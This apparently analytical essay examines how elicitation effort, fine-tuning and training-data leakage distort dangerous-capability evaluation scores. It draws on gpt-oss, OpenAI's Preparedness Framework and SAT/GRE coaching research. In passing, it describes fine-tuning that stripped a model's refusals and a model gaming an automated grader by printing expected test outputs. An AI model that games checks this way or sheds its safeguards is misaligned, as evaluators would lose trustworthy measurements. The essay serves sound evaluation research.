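# Separating elicitation effort and data exposure from underlying capability in dangerous-capability evaluations

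## How capability tests are used to set safety thresholds

AI developers and some governments run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test new models for abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping someone make a pathogen or break into a computer network. Developers use the results to judge whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of ability above which their policies require stronger safeguards before they release the model or, at the highest levels, continue developing it. This works only if scores track ability, but a score also depends on how hard the testers worked to get the model's best performance and on whether the model had already been trained on the test or something like it.

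One model can get two very different scores on the same test. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested the larger model on long-answer questions about creating biological threats. The released version scored 0.0 because it refused to answer. After further training, the model scored higher than human experts.

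Which of these numbers describes the model depends on who will be using it. Zero is accurate for someone who downloads gpt-oss and simply asks it questions, but far too low for someone prepared to retrain it first. People had already made and shared "uncensored" versions of many earlier open models. The higher number may overstate the ability of the model OpenAI was about to release. Wallace and colleagues attribute the rise partly to the end of the refusals and partly to better biology, so some of the ability may have come from the extra training.

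### How developers build a model

A language model is a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. The larger gpt-oss model has about 117 billion. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the developer adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next in an enormous body of text. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a training set of trillions of tokens (words and fragments of words) with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. The company used filters that removed harmful material, especially about hazardous biology. Pretraining gives a model most of its knowledge, and can also expose it to test questions that someone has posted on the web.

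The developer then post-trains the model by setting it problems and rewarding good answers, which is called reinforcement learning. This stage taught gpt-oss to reason in writing before answering, to use tools, and to refuse certain requests. Because of those refusals, the 0.0 on the biology questions is a product of post-training and is weak evidence of what the model had learned before.

A deployed model runs inside other software, and someone has to choose its settings and tools. The gpt-oss models, for example, have three levels of reasoning effort and can search the web and run Python code. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, the larger model scored 5.2% at low effort without tools and 19.0% at high effort with them, using the same weights.

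### What the tests measure

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests a model on tasks that stand in for parts of a harmful project, though most of the tasks are harmless in themselves. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 108 questions, each of which describes a common laboratory procedure that contains a deliberate, serious mistake, gives the result of following the procedure, and asks for the fix. Nineteen scientists with doctorates and laboratory experience had a median score of 42% on this test, and every model in OpenAI's comparison, including the retrained gpt-oss, scored lower. In cybersecurity, testers often use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable program and retrieve a hidden piece of text. They also use cyber ranges, which are small imitation networks where an attack takes several steps.

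A construct is the ability a tester wants to measure. For the 108 questions, the construct is skill at troubleshooting laboratory work, while the score is the percentage of planted mistakes that the model fixed. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a set of research priorities from an international conference on AI safety, defines validity as how well a tool "actually measures what it claims to measure". It is more useful to judge validity for a particular conclusion than for the test as a whole. A high score on the 108 questions would be decent evidence that a model can find errors on paper. It would be weaker evidence that a novice with the model's help could get an experiment to work, and weaker still for gpt-oss, which reads only text and cannot look at a culture dish.

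### From a score to a decision

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have policies that tie safeguards to what a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI systems that speed up AI research. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, compared with what they could do using the tools of 2021. It is Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can engineer a biological threat from start to finish without human help once connected to equipment. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it deploys a High model, and during development as well if the model is Critical. It promises to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified what those safeguards should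 be.

No test directly measures "meaningful counterfactual assistance", so OpenAI assesses it in steps. It first runs automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score chosen beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached that capability level. Staff compile the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel. The panel can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the capability threshold, or ask for deeper work, such as probing by human experts or a laboratory study. It considers all the evidence, including how sound the tests were, and advises on safeguards and release. The company's leadership accepts or rejects its recommendations.

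Under these steps, a high score prompts debate, but if every score stays below its threshold, the panel may recommend no further action without anyone having to check whether the testers tried hard enough. OpenAI did check with gpt-oss. The default model stayed below the indicative thresholds in all three areas, and the panel then reviewed the retrained versions and concluded that they had not reached High in biology or cybersecurity either. The jump from 0.0 to better than expert did not change the decision. The retrained model was still worse than experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures.

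OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework is version 2, from April 2025, which the company was still applying in September 2026. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to address legal requirements in California and the European Union, and described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. By August 18, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for the safety documentation that should precede large training runs. The company was still preparing a framework to codify them.

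GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity and was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, concluded that, given the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI judged its strengthened safeguards sufficient and released the model on September 3 alongside its *Safety overview* (2026), with narrower access to the most advanced cyber abilities than to the rest.

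The threshold led to about four weeks of tighter controls and partial delays, the first of which came before OpenAI was sure. Acting on "cannot rule out" is cautious, but it depends heavily on the testers' effort, because a low score on a weak test can easily seem to rule out an ability when it does not.

### What moves a score besides ability

Elicitation is the work testers do after a model is trained to draw out its best performance on a task. It can be as simple as prompting the model to break a problem into parts. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, also lists giving the model a command line, generating several answers and keeping the best, and building a scaffold. A scaffold is software around a model that lets it plan, use tools, retry and keep notes. A typical scaffold runs the model's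 code, sends back the error message and asks for another attempt. According to the institute, research has found that such techniques can bring gains comparable to using five to twenty times as much computation in training. If that is right, a tester who skips elicitation is in effect testing a model with much less training than the one a skilled attacker would have.

Fine-tuning goes further because it changes an existing model's weights by training it more on chosen examples or rewards. For instance, OpenAI rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests until the model refused almost none of them.

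Data exposure is any overlap between a test and what a model encounters in training or during the test session. A model that has read virology textbooks has had exposure relevant to a virology test, but this doesn't invalidate the result, since an attacker would benefit from the same knowledge. Practice on the test's format is a less clear case. For the cybersecurity version of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on high-school and college-level capture-the-flag challenges and kept the professional ones for the final test, so the model knew the kind of task but hadn't seen the questions. A model with a web browser may also find answers online during the test, so OpenAI blocked certain sites, ran an automatic check for cheating and had people review every flagged session.

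The simplest form of exposure is item leakage, the presence of actual test questions or answers in the training data. OpenAI worried that leakage had affected Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, because the flaws were public and the attacks may have been too. The company therefore built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, and it also found and used two flaws that no one had disclosed, which leaked answers can hardly explain. OpenAI adds that the results describe Astra with a special level of access for security work, not the ordinary product, which raises a milder form of the gpt-oss question.

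### Two errors in opposite directions

Too little elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. This is the most serious kind of error for a safety policy, because the developer may release the model without safeguards it needs. OpenAI accepts this point in principle and treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in real use.

Item leakage inflates the score, because the model answers from memory and testers credit it with an ability it may lack on new problems. For a safety decision, this error seems safer than underestimating the model, since it leads to unnecessary caution, but it also makes high scores easier to dismiss. If the questions have been on the web for years, a developer facing an expensive delay can use that to discount a high score, and will sometimes be right.

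The errors can also occur together and cancel. Suppose that a model, with all the help a determined attacker could give it, can solve 60 of 100 tasks that it has never seen. One group of testers elicits well and uses fresh questions. Another group elicits poorly, which loses 20 tasks, and uses a test with leaked answers, which wins 20 back:

- Careful test: 60 − 0 + 0 = 60
- Careless test: 60 − 20 + 20 = 60

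The careless testers got the right score by luck, and they couldn't tell this from the score itself. A score that looks plausible or matches someone else's is therefore no evidence that either error is absent.

Correcting only one of the errors improves the test by any ordinary standard, but it can make the estimate of capability less accurate. Suppose the developer has set its threshold at 50. If the careless testers replace the leaked questions with equally hard new ones but keep their poor elicitation, the score drops to 40, and they clear a model that belongs above the threshold. If they improve the elicitation but keep the leaked questions, the score is between 60 and 80, depending on how many of the leaked questions the model could have solved without having seen the answers.

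### The same difficulty in schools

Educational measurement, the field that designs and checks school and admissions tests, has dealt with a version of this problem for decades. Examiners cannot observe mathematical ability directly, so they infer it from answers, which preparation can change. A pupil who spends a year learning algebra and a pupil who memorises last year's paper both score higher, but the second pupil's score is too high, as a model's is when test questions have leaked. A third pupil knows the algebra but loses marks because they have never seen a multiple-choice answer sheet. Their score is too low, much as a model's is when it has been poorly elicited.

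Education researchers have had to work out how much of a gain in test scores comes from learning and how much from preparing for a particular test, usually without being able to undo the preparation and retest the same pupil. AI testers, by contrast, can copy a model, retrain the copy and compare it with the original, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. But outside testers rarely get to see the trillions of words a model was trained on, whereas a school usually has a fair idea of what its pupils have read.

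## What it means to say a model has a capability

Linguistics makes a distinction similar to the one between pupils' knowledge and their marks. Noam Chomsky's *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) separates competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that language in real situations. People often make false starts and slips when they speak because memory and attention also affect speech, so Chomsky's theory describes an ideal speaker whose memory and attention have no limits.

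Psychologists who study infants and animals turned this distinction into a way of testing. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of babies, who know that things fall but drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands. Psychologists detected this knowledge by showing babies puppet shows. The babies stared longer at an object that floated in the air than at one that rested on a surface. The same approach can confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees might fail to speak English only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. This is better evidence of a missing ability than a chimpanzee's failure to speak, because signing doesn't depend on the vocal tract.

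Elicitation tries to remove obstacles that keep an AI model from showing an ability, but it is often unclear what counts as an obstacle. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe a dispute about letter puzzles, in which a model sees how one string of letters changes and must change another in the same way. Models matched or beat the average person, but their scores dropped when researchers shuffled the alphabet. One group concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Another replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly unless they could run Python code. The groups disagree about whether counting is part of the ability or an obstacle to showing it.

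Millière and Rathkopf define competence for machines as the computational capacity to meet a standard "under ideal conditions". Chomsky could specify ideal conditions for grammar because a person's grammar is plausibly separate from their memory. Ideal conditions are harder to specify for breaking into a computer network, where much of the work depends on notes, tools and time.

A score is one step further from competence than performance is, because it also depends on the grader. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a model that has had only pretraining may fail a test of whether it can track a character's mistaken belief because it can't reply in the required format, even though it assigns a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong one. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests treating those probabilities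 as the model's competence and its replies to prompts as its performance. That works for grammar, where a tester can compare the probabilities of two sentences, but there is no similar comparison for a week-long laboratory project.

### Four hard cases

Researchers use the word "capability" in at least five ways, which come apart in cases like these:

- A model knows how to do a task but refuses, as gpt-oss did with OpenAI's biology questions.
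- A model solves a problem only because the solution was in its training data, and fails on new problems of the same kind.
- A network with random weights knows nothing, but its owner can give it unlimited training.
- Two models change places as spending grows. Model A solves 40% of tasks at $10 per task and 45% at $1,000, while model B solves 20% and 70%.

### A hidden trait

Psychologists often treat an ability as a latent trait, a quantity that nobody can observe directly but that explains why some people do better than others across many questions. Item response theory, which is behind many adaptive exams, gives each test-taker an ability θ. Each question has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which is how sharply it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. The chance of a correct answer is

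P(correct) = σ(aθ − b)

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. If a is 1 and b is 2, someone with an ability of 1 has a 27% chance and someone with an ability of 3 has a 73% chance. Testers give many questions to many test-takers and look for the values that fit best. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applied this to 192 models and 5,255 questions about harmful compliance, needless refusal and truthfulness. Three fixed tests of 25 questions each were enough to recover the three traits behind the answers.

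Most AI tests report only the percentage correct. Jo and Wilson (2025) point out in *Position* that this assumes a score is true ability plus random errors that average out. With AI models, the errors often don't average out, because a change in wording or settings can push scores consistently in one direction.

Item response theory produces a low ability estimate for a model that refuses to answer, unless the testers treat willingness as a separate trait. The method can flag suspicious patterns of answers, but a model that has memorised the whole test will just appear very able.

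*The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) stresses that the trait also describes differences between test-takers rather than what happens inside one of them. Suppose 70% of people at some level of ability get a question right. Each of them might have a 70% chance of getting it right, or 70% of them might always get it right and the rest never. To tell which is true, a psychologist would have to ask the same person repeatedly, wiping their memory each time. AI testers can do this easily because every new session starts from the same weights, so they can learn things about a single model that psychologists can't learn about a single person.

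### Success whenever the model tries

The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin propose that a model can do something if there are conditions in which it reliably succeeds when it tries. An answer counts as an attempt at addition, for example, if addition explains it better than anything else does, so a model can try without having intentions. Testers can check for attempts by changing the question. Suppose a prompt tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is correct, but it would still be 57 if the question were 24 + 34, so the model was not adding. Testers discard the answers that were not attempts and calculate the success rate on the rest. They repeat this with different prompts and settings, because reliable success under one set of conditions is enough to show the capability.

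On this account, gpt-oss's score of 0.0 is not evidence that it lacks the ability, because refusing a task is not attempting it. A model that recites a memorised solution does not have the general ability, because it will give the same solution even after a tester changes a detail that matters. Harding and Sharadin treat a retrained network as a new model, so in their view an untrained network can't do anything, however much it could be trained.

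The account is problematic for a model that never tries. *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals* (Kittle, 2023) discusses Lehrer and Chisholm's objection that "would succeed if they tried" can be true of someone who is unable to try. If a developer's safety training worked so well that no prompt ever produced an attempt, the model might still count as capable even though no user could get any help from it. Whether users can make the model try matters a great deal for a safety threshold.

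### The highest score in a particular deployment

Some safety researchers define a capability as an upper bound on the score a model will reach on some measure of risk in a stated deployment. Under this definition, evaluators test a model by finding people at least as skilled as its likely users and seeing how high a score they can get from it. The evaluators still need a further argument to show that nobody else would get a higher score.

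The refusing model's capability now depends on how people access it. If they use a company's website, it depends on whether they can talk the model out of refusing. If they have the weights, they can retrain it. A memorised solution counts as a capability whenever the same task comes up in real use, such as when an attacker wants a working copy of a published exploit.

A bound also differs from an average. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present if a model's average performance over many prompts is well above a baseline. By that standard, a model that gives dangerous help in response to one prompt in a thousand would probably count as lacking the capability. The average is a sensible description of ordinary use, but it doesn't account for an attacker who searches for the one prompt that works.

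### Potential after standard training

Another approach is to measure models' potential by giving each the same training for a task and then testing how well it performs. *The Master Key Hypothesis* distinguishes latent capabilities, which testers can bring out by prompting or by steering (adjusting a model's internal activity as it runs), from absent ones, which require training. Measuring potential does not separate the two, because it only records performance after training.

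The amount of training has to be fixed because, with no limit, the owner could turn the blank network into a copy of any model of the same design, so it would count as having every capability that any of those models has. If the owner could train it for only an hour, it would count as having almost none.

### A score for each budget

The last account replaces the single number with a curve showing the score a user could reach for each amount of money, time and skill. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) takes a similar approach for one fixed budget of computation. It separates tasks a model has practically no chance of solving from those it solves reliably, with an uncertain group between them, so that a lucky guess doesn't count as an ability. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which studies models that handle images as well as text, also makes capability depend on what testers provide.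 A model gets three values for the same task: one with no help on the preliminary steps, one with correct answers to those steps, and one with wrong answers.

On this account, model A is more capable at $10 and model B at $1,000, and there is no further question about which is more capable overall. The curve also distinguishes the refusing model from the blank network, although both can eventually reach a high score. The refusing model's score may jump after some cheap retraining, while the blank network's stays near zero until someone has spent most of what it costs to build a model.

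| What "capability" means | Knows but refuses | Memorised the solution | Blank network, unlimited training | Scores that cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden trait | Low, unless willingness is a separate trait | High, if the whole test leaked | Low before training | No single ranking |
| Success whenever it tries | Capable | Not capable in general | Not capable | B, if only the best conditions count |
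| Highest score in a deployment | Depends on whether users can get past refusals | Capable, if the same task comes up | Capable only if users can afford the training | Depends on what users can spend |
| Potential after standard training | Capable, if the training removes refusals | Depends on how much it learns for new problems | Depends entirely on the amount of training | Depends on the standard budget |
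| Score for each budget | Capable at low cost | Cheap on old problems, costly or impossible on new ones | Capable at very high cost | A at $10, B at $1,000 |

### Why the parts of a score do not add up

We can write a score as s(m, e, x), where m is the model as its developer delivers it, e is the elicitation, including any fine-tuning by the testers, and x is the exposure. This notation treats the rest of the test as fixed. Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that the scoring rule, the sampling and the assumed attacker can each also change the rate at which a model produces harmful answers, even when the model stays the same.

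Suppose testers have 100 tasks and two copies of a model. They train one copy on published solutions to some of the tasks and leave the other alone, then test both copies with a plain prompt and with tools. These are invented results:

| | Plain prompt | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| No exposure | 20% | 40% |
| Exposure | 50% | 55% |

Tools add 20 points for the unexposed copy but only 5 for the exposed one. Exposure adds 30 points with a plain prompt and 15 with tools. The simplest explanation is that the two kinds of help overlap:

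- 20 tasks need no help
- 5 tasks need tools
- 15 tasks need the published solutions
- 15 tasks need one or the other, and either will do

When the model has both, there is no fact about which of them is responsible for the last 15 tasks.

This problem didn't arise in the earlier example of the careful and careless testers because the two effects were assumed to be independent. Jo and Wilson offer a similar sum as a more realistic model of AI scores. It adds ability, separate shifts for wording, settings and context, and random error. If the effects in the table added up, the exposed copy with tools would score 20 + 20 + 30 = 70%, not 55%.

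The overlap makes it risky to correct a score by subtraction. A tester who has only the 55% result, and knows from other work that tools add 20 points and exposure adds 30, would conclude that the model's real ability is 5%. Using the two smaller effects would give 35%. The unexposed copy with a plain prompt scored 20%. Averaging the larger and smaller effects gives 12.5 points for tools and 22.5 for exposure, which add up to the full 35-point difference. But averaging is a convention for dividing that difference, and the tester would need all four results to apply it.

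Changing the scale doesn't help much. On the scale that item response theory uses, tools still raise the score about five times as much without exposure as with it. The effects of tools and exposure would add up on a scale that spaced 20%, 40%, 50% and 55% equally, but there would be no reason to choose that scale except to get this result.

Real tests have many more than two settings. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) calculates that if nine independent settings each kept 95% of the best possible result, together they would keep only 63%. At 90% each, they would keep 39%. The paper adds that these figures are only illustrative, because in practice the settings interact and can compensate for one another.

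### Whether "underlying capability" exists

One might conclude that "underlying capability" doesn't refer to anything. Every result is a score s(m, e, x) for a model m under some choice of elicitation e and data exposure x, and neither e nor x has a natural zero. Even a plain prompt is one that somebody chose, and a model that has read nothing can't do anything. Taking the highest score over every possible kind of elicitation doesn't work either, because with unlimited training an untrained network would do as well as any other. "Underlying capability" would then just mean the score at whatever point between these extremes people happen to find natural. *Latent variables* (Borsboom, 2009) opens with the psychologist B. F. Skinner's warning that people are in trouble once they have "formed the noun 'ability' from the adjective 'able'". Gringras and Salahshoor argue, more practically, that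 a claim about capability that leaves out the elicitation is really a claim about a test configuration.

Psychologists have had this argument about human traits. Operationalists hold that a latent trait exists only through the equations that define it. Peterson notes in *Methodological empiricism* that this view conflicts with the rigorous methods of psychological measurement. If a trait were only what a test computes, it would make little sense to ask whether the test measured it well. Borsboom and colleagues argue that latent-trait models are hard to justify unless the trait is real.

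I would not deny that there is something real in the weights.

The retraining that raised gpt-oss's biology score would have barely raised the score of an untrained network, so the two differed before any testing began. But that difference, though real, need not be a single number, and the curve of score against elicitation budget already describes it.

A safety threshold doesn't need a single number for the model alone. It needs to know what a certain kind of user could do with the model, which can be written as

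C(m, B) = the highest s(m, e, x) over every e that budget B allows

where B includes skill and time as well as money, and x is the exposure that would apply in real use. This is well defined in the way that the boiling point of water is: there is no answer until someone states the pressure, and then there is exactly one.

In the two-by-two example, suppose tools are the best elicitation available to the attackers. The relevant score is 40% if their targets are new, because the published solutions won't help them, and 55% if they want to repeat the published attacks. The 20% score, which looks most like the model's "underlying" ability, is too low in both cases.

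OpenAI's High threshold for biology partly does this, but it doesn't specify an amount of money or time. Two evaluators could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model is High, because one assumes a weekend of work and the other assumes a year.

C(m, B) is hard to measure because it depends on the best elicitation that the budget allows, and testers see results only from the methods they tried. It can also rise after release without any change to the model's weights, because better tools and methods allow better elicitation on the same budget.

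## What coaching does to test scores

Researchers have studied coaching, or preparation aimed at a particular test, most thoroughly for the SAT, an American college admissions exam. In the years these studies cover, the SAT had a verbal and a mathematics section, each scored from 200 to 800. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, was about 100 points per section, so a gain of 10 points is small and a gain of 60 is large. Coaching companies advertised gains of more than 100 points over the two sections, while the College Board, which sponsors the exam, said in 1965 that the average gain was under 10 points per section. Both had a stake in the answer, and many of the studies came from Educational Testing Service (ETS), which writes the exam.

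### Three ways to raise a score

Samuel Messick, a psychologist who led research at ETS, thought it was a mistake to ask only whether coaching works. In *Issues of Effectiveness and Equity in the Coaching Controversy* (1981), he separates three things preparation can do, each with a different effect on validity.

Coaching can improve the ability being tested. A student who spends months reading difficult prose gets a higher verbal score because they read better, and the score is as valid as before. The AI equivalent is training a model on the subject, such as teaching it more virology before a virology test.

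Preparation can also remove obstacles such as an unfamiliar format, bad pacing or not knowing when to guess. The score then rises and reflects the student's real ability more accurately. AI testers remove similar obstacles when they fix a confusing prompt or an output format that the grader can't read.

Coaching can also teach tricks, such as ruling out answers by their wording. These raise the score without improving the ability being tested, which makes the score less valid. A model can raise its score in the same way by exploiting the grader, for example by writing a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected outputs. Messick considered tricks a minor problem in professionally made exams, but that is harder to assume for AI tests, many of which are new and marked by software.

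The Carnegie Foundation's *Coaching and Test Validity* (2007) shows how each route affects a student who falls just short of a pass mark. If coaching improves their ability, they pass and go on to do well. If they already had the ability and coaching removes an obstacle, it corrects a wrongful rejection. If it only teaches them tricks, the college admits someone who will struggle. When testers use a capability threshold, the counterpart of the wrongful rejection is clearing a dangerous model.

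The essay adds that research on how often each outcome occurs is "conspicuous by its absence". Most studies have measured only how much scores rise.

### The SAT experiments

The best way to measure the rise is to decide at random who gets coached, so that the coached and uncoached groups otherwise differ only by chance. Franklin Evans and Lewis Pike did this in the early 1970s with 417 students from 12 high schools. Each coached student spent seven weeks of Saturday classes preparing for one of three kinds of mathematics question. Evans and Pike's best estimate of the effect was about 25 points. Coaching raised scores more on the two kinds with more complicated formats than on ordinary mathematics problems.

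Donald Alderman and Donald Powers ran a similar experiment on the verbal section at eight schools that already had their own preparation programmes. Some programmes had more applicants than places, and others could delay some students, so the researchers could choose at random who went first. The programmes raised verbal scores by about 4 to 16 points.

Even these figures may be too high. Briggs (2002), in *SAT Coaching, Bias and Causal Inference*, points out that the uncoached students in Alderman and Powers' study took an old version of the SAT that didn't count, and knew they would be coached later. At three of the eight schools, their average score was lower than on an earlier official test, although students usually improve with time. They may not have been trying, in which case some of the apparent benefit of coaching came from their lack of effort.

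### Why other studies found much larger gains

Some studies had no uncoached group. In 1961, Nathaniel Pallone reported an average verbal gain of 98 points for about 20 boys who took a daily reading course for six weeks. A 1965 study of military preparatory schools found gains of 58 verbal and 79 mathematics points. As estimates of the effect of coaching, these figures also include whatever the students would have gained anyway by getting older and retaking the test, which can be a lot. In a national sample, Briggs (2001), in *The Effect of Admissions Test Preparation*, found that scores rose by an average of about 60 points over the two sections combined from the PSAT, a preliminary version of the exam, to the SAT.

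A comparison group removes this error but can leave another, called self-selection, because students mostly choose whether to be coached. In Briggs's sample, the coached students came from wealthier families, studied for more hours outside school, and were more likely to use private tutors and preparation books and to have parents who urged them to prepare. If such students would have improved faster than the others even without the course, a simple comparison overstates the course's effect. Adjusting only for PSAT scores, Briggs estimated that coaching added 33 points over the two sections. Adjusting also for background, schoolwork, motivation and other preparation reduced the estimate to 21.

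The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, investigated coaching companies in the late 1970s. It compared the records of 556 coached students in the New York area with those of 1,566 other students. The first analysis estimated that one company's course, which gave about 20 hours to each section, raised scores by 55 points in verbal and 40 in mathematics. The commission's headquarters objected that the two groups had different backgrounds. A second analysis adjusted for these differences and estimated a gain of about 30 points per section from that course and almost none from another company's.

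Donald Rock of ETS then looked at how fast the coached students had been improving before their course. Their verbal scores had already been rising faster than those of the other students, though their mathematics scores had not. According to Briggs, adjusting for this reduced the estimated verbal effect to 17 points. Messick (1980), in *The Effectiveness of Coaching for the SAT*, reports effects of about 11 points in verbal and 30 in mathematics after the same kind of adjustment, but still attributes them to both coaching and self-selection.

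*Effects of Coaching on SAT I* (Powers and Rock, 1998) used a national survey of more than 4,000 people who took the exam in 1995–96, about 500 of whom had taken coaching courses outside school. Several methods of adjusting for differences between coached and uncoached test takers gave estimates that coaching raised verbal scores by 6 to 12 points and mathematics scores by 13 to 26 points, perhaps a quarter of what coaching companies claimed.

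The agreement between methods is reassuring, but adjustment can go wrong in ways that are hard to see. In a 2002 analysis, Briggs also used a technique that models the student's decision to get coached as well as the score. Ordinary adjustment gave a combined effect of about 30 points, while the two most plausible versions of this technique gave about 60. Small changes in the assumptions about who seeks coaching changed the estimate a lot. The evidence is good enough to reject the advertised gains as typical, but not to estimate the true effect to within 10 points.

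### Hours of coaching and points gained

Messick and Jungeblut (1980), in *Time and Method in Coaching for the SAT*, compared the length of courses with their effects on scores across the studies then available. Longer courses had larger effects, with rank correlations above 0.7. A correlation of 1 would mean that the longer of any two courses always had the larger effect, and 0 would mean no relation. But the relation was roughly logarithmic, so each further gain of the same size required multiplying the hours by roughly the same factor.

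To see what this implies, suppose that 10 hours of coaching on one section adds 10 points and that every doubling of the hours adds another 10. If h is the number of hours, then

gain = 10 + 10 × log₂(h/10)

| Hours on one section | Points gained |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 20 |
| 40 | 30 |
| 80 | 40 |
| 160 | 50 |

These numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern Messick and Jungeblut describe. Raising the gain from 10 points to 20 takes 10 more hours, and raising it from 40 to 50 takes 80 more. A daily school class has 40 to 50 hours of teaching in a semester, so gaining 50 points on each of the two sections would take about seven such classes. Messick and Jungeblut concluded that average gains much above 20 to 30 points a section would soon require nearly full-time schooling. Plots of AI agents' scores against the computing power they use often have a similar shape.

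Messick and Jungeblut note that longer courses also tended to spend more of their time teaching the subject and less on practice questions. The gains at the left end of the curve may therefore come mostly from familiarity with the exam, and those at the right end mostly from learning the subject.

There is also some doubt about whether the curve is real. When Briggs (2005), in *Meta-Analysis*, repeated the calculation with newer studies, the correlation fell from 0.71 to 0.46 for the verbal section and from 0.71 to 0.48 for mathematics. Leaving out studies without a control group lowered the correlations further, to 0.31 and 0.41. In another collection of studies, differences in course length accounted for 37% of the variation in effects among the non-randomised studies, but less than 1% among the randomised ones. The largest gain Alderman and Powers found, 28 points, came from the school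 with the shortest programme, at five hours.

Extra hours may still raise scores. Almost all the randomised courses were shorter than 30 hours, so they provide little evidence about the long courses on which the curve mainly depends. But Briggs shows that the evidence for long courses comes largely from weak studies, including several estimates from the military preparatory schools, where students had about 300 hours of teaching on each section.

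Briggs also tested whether the results of older studies could predict those of new ones. Betsy Jane Becker's meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, had related 70 estimates of coaching effects to features of the courses and the research. Briggs applied its four models to 24 later estimates. The typical error was between 14 and 29 points, about as large as most of the effects. For mathematics, the most accurate model ignored every feature and predicted an effect of 30 points each time.

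One reason is that a few unusual studies can strongly influence such models. Becker's model of course content suggested that verbal teaching and practice questions made courses much more effective. But nearly every course had both, and the only one with neither was a speed-reading class for students already at university. A curve of scores against elicitation effort would be open to the same criticism if it combined different teams' work on different AI models. Testers can avoid this by giving copies of one model different amounts of help.

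### A test that changed after four hours of study

The Graduate Record Examination (GRE), which American universities use for postgraduate admissions, added an analytical section in 1977, scored from 200 to 800. Swinton and Powers (1983), in *A study of the effects of special preparation on GRE analytical scores*, gave 25 volunteers a short course on it. The volunteers scored about 66 points higher on the section than other candidates at the same university, after adjustment for verbal and quantitative scores.

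Because the volunteers had selected themselves, the researchers followed up with an experiment. They mailed practice tests, explanations and advice to randomly chosen candidates four to five weeks before the exam (Powers and Swinton, 1982, *Effects of Self-Study of Test Familiarization Materials for the Analytical Section*). The mailing went to 6,600 people (Powers and Swinton, 1984, *Effects of self-study for coachable test item types*), and the researchers encouraged about half of them to use the materials. About four hours of study at home raised scores by about 53 points. In the Evans and Pike experiment, 21 hours of classes plus homework had raised scores by about 25 points.

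Coaching raised scores on two kinds of GRE question. In "analysis of explanations", candidates followed a fixed sequence of steps to classify statements about a short passage. In "logical diagrams", they chose the drawing that showed how several groups of things overlapped. Preparation hardly improved scores on a third kind, analytical reasoning. The GRE's governing board removed the two coachable kinds in October 1981, rather than keeping all three and making sure that everyone had the practice materials.

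Preparation may have produced the 53 points largely by removing an obstacle that kept candidates from showing their ability, rather than by teaching them tricks. Powers later compared ten groups of candidates randomly assigned different preparation, and found that analytical scores were *more* closely related to university grades in the groups that had spent more time preparing. Ten groups provide only modest evidence, but the unprepared candidates' scores were probably the misleading ones.

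### Screening questions for practice effects

ETS noticed the problem with these questions by accident. It tries out new questions in an extra, unscored section of a live exam. In October 1978, analytical questions tested this way were harder than expected when they appeared in the scored sections. One possible explanation was that candidates in the trial had seen them in the fifth and last section, after practising on similar questions earlier the same day.

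Swinton, Wild and Wallmark (1983), in *Investigation of Practice Effects on Item Types in the Graduate Record Examinations*, tested this by changing the order. They took three versions of each set of questions and gave them to 12 groups of about 1,400 candidates, so that every version came first for some groups and second for others. If a version was easier when it came second, the likely cause was the practice that candidates had just had. The averages below are over the six comparisons for each kind of question:

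| Kind of question | Number of questions | Extra correct answers when taken second |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of explanations | 40 | 2.4 |
| Logical diagrams | 15 | 0.7 |
| Analytical and logical reasoning | 15 | 0.0 |

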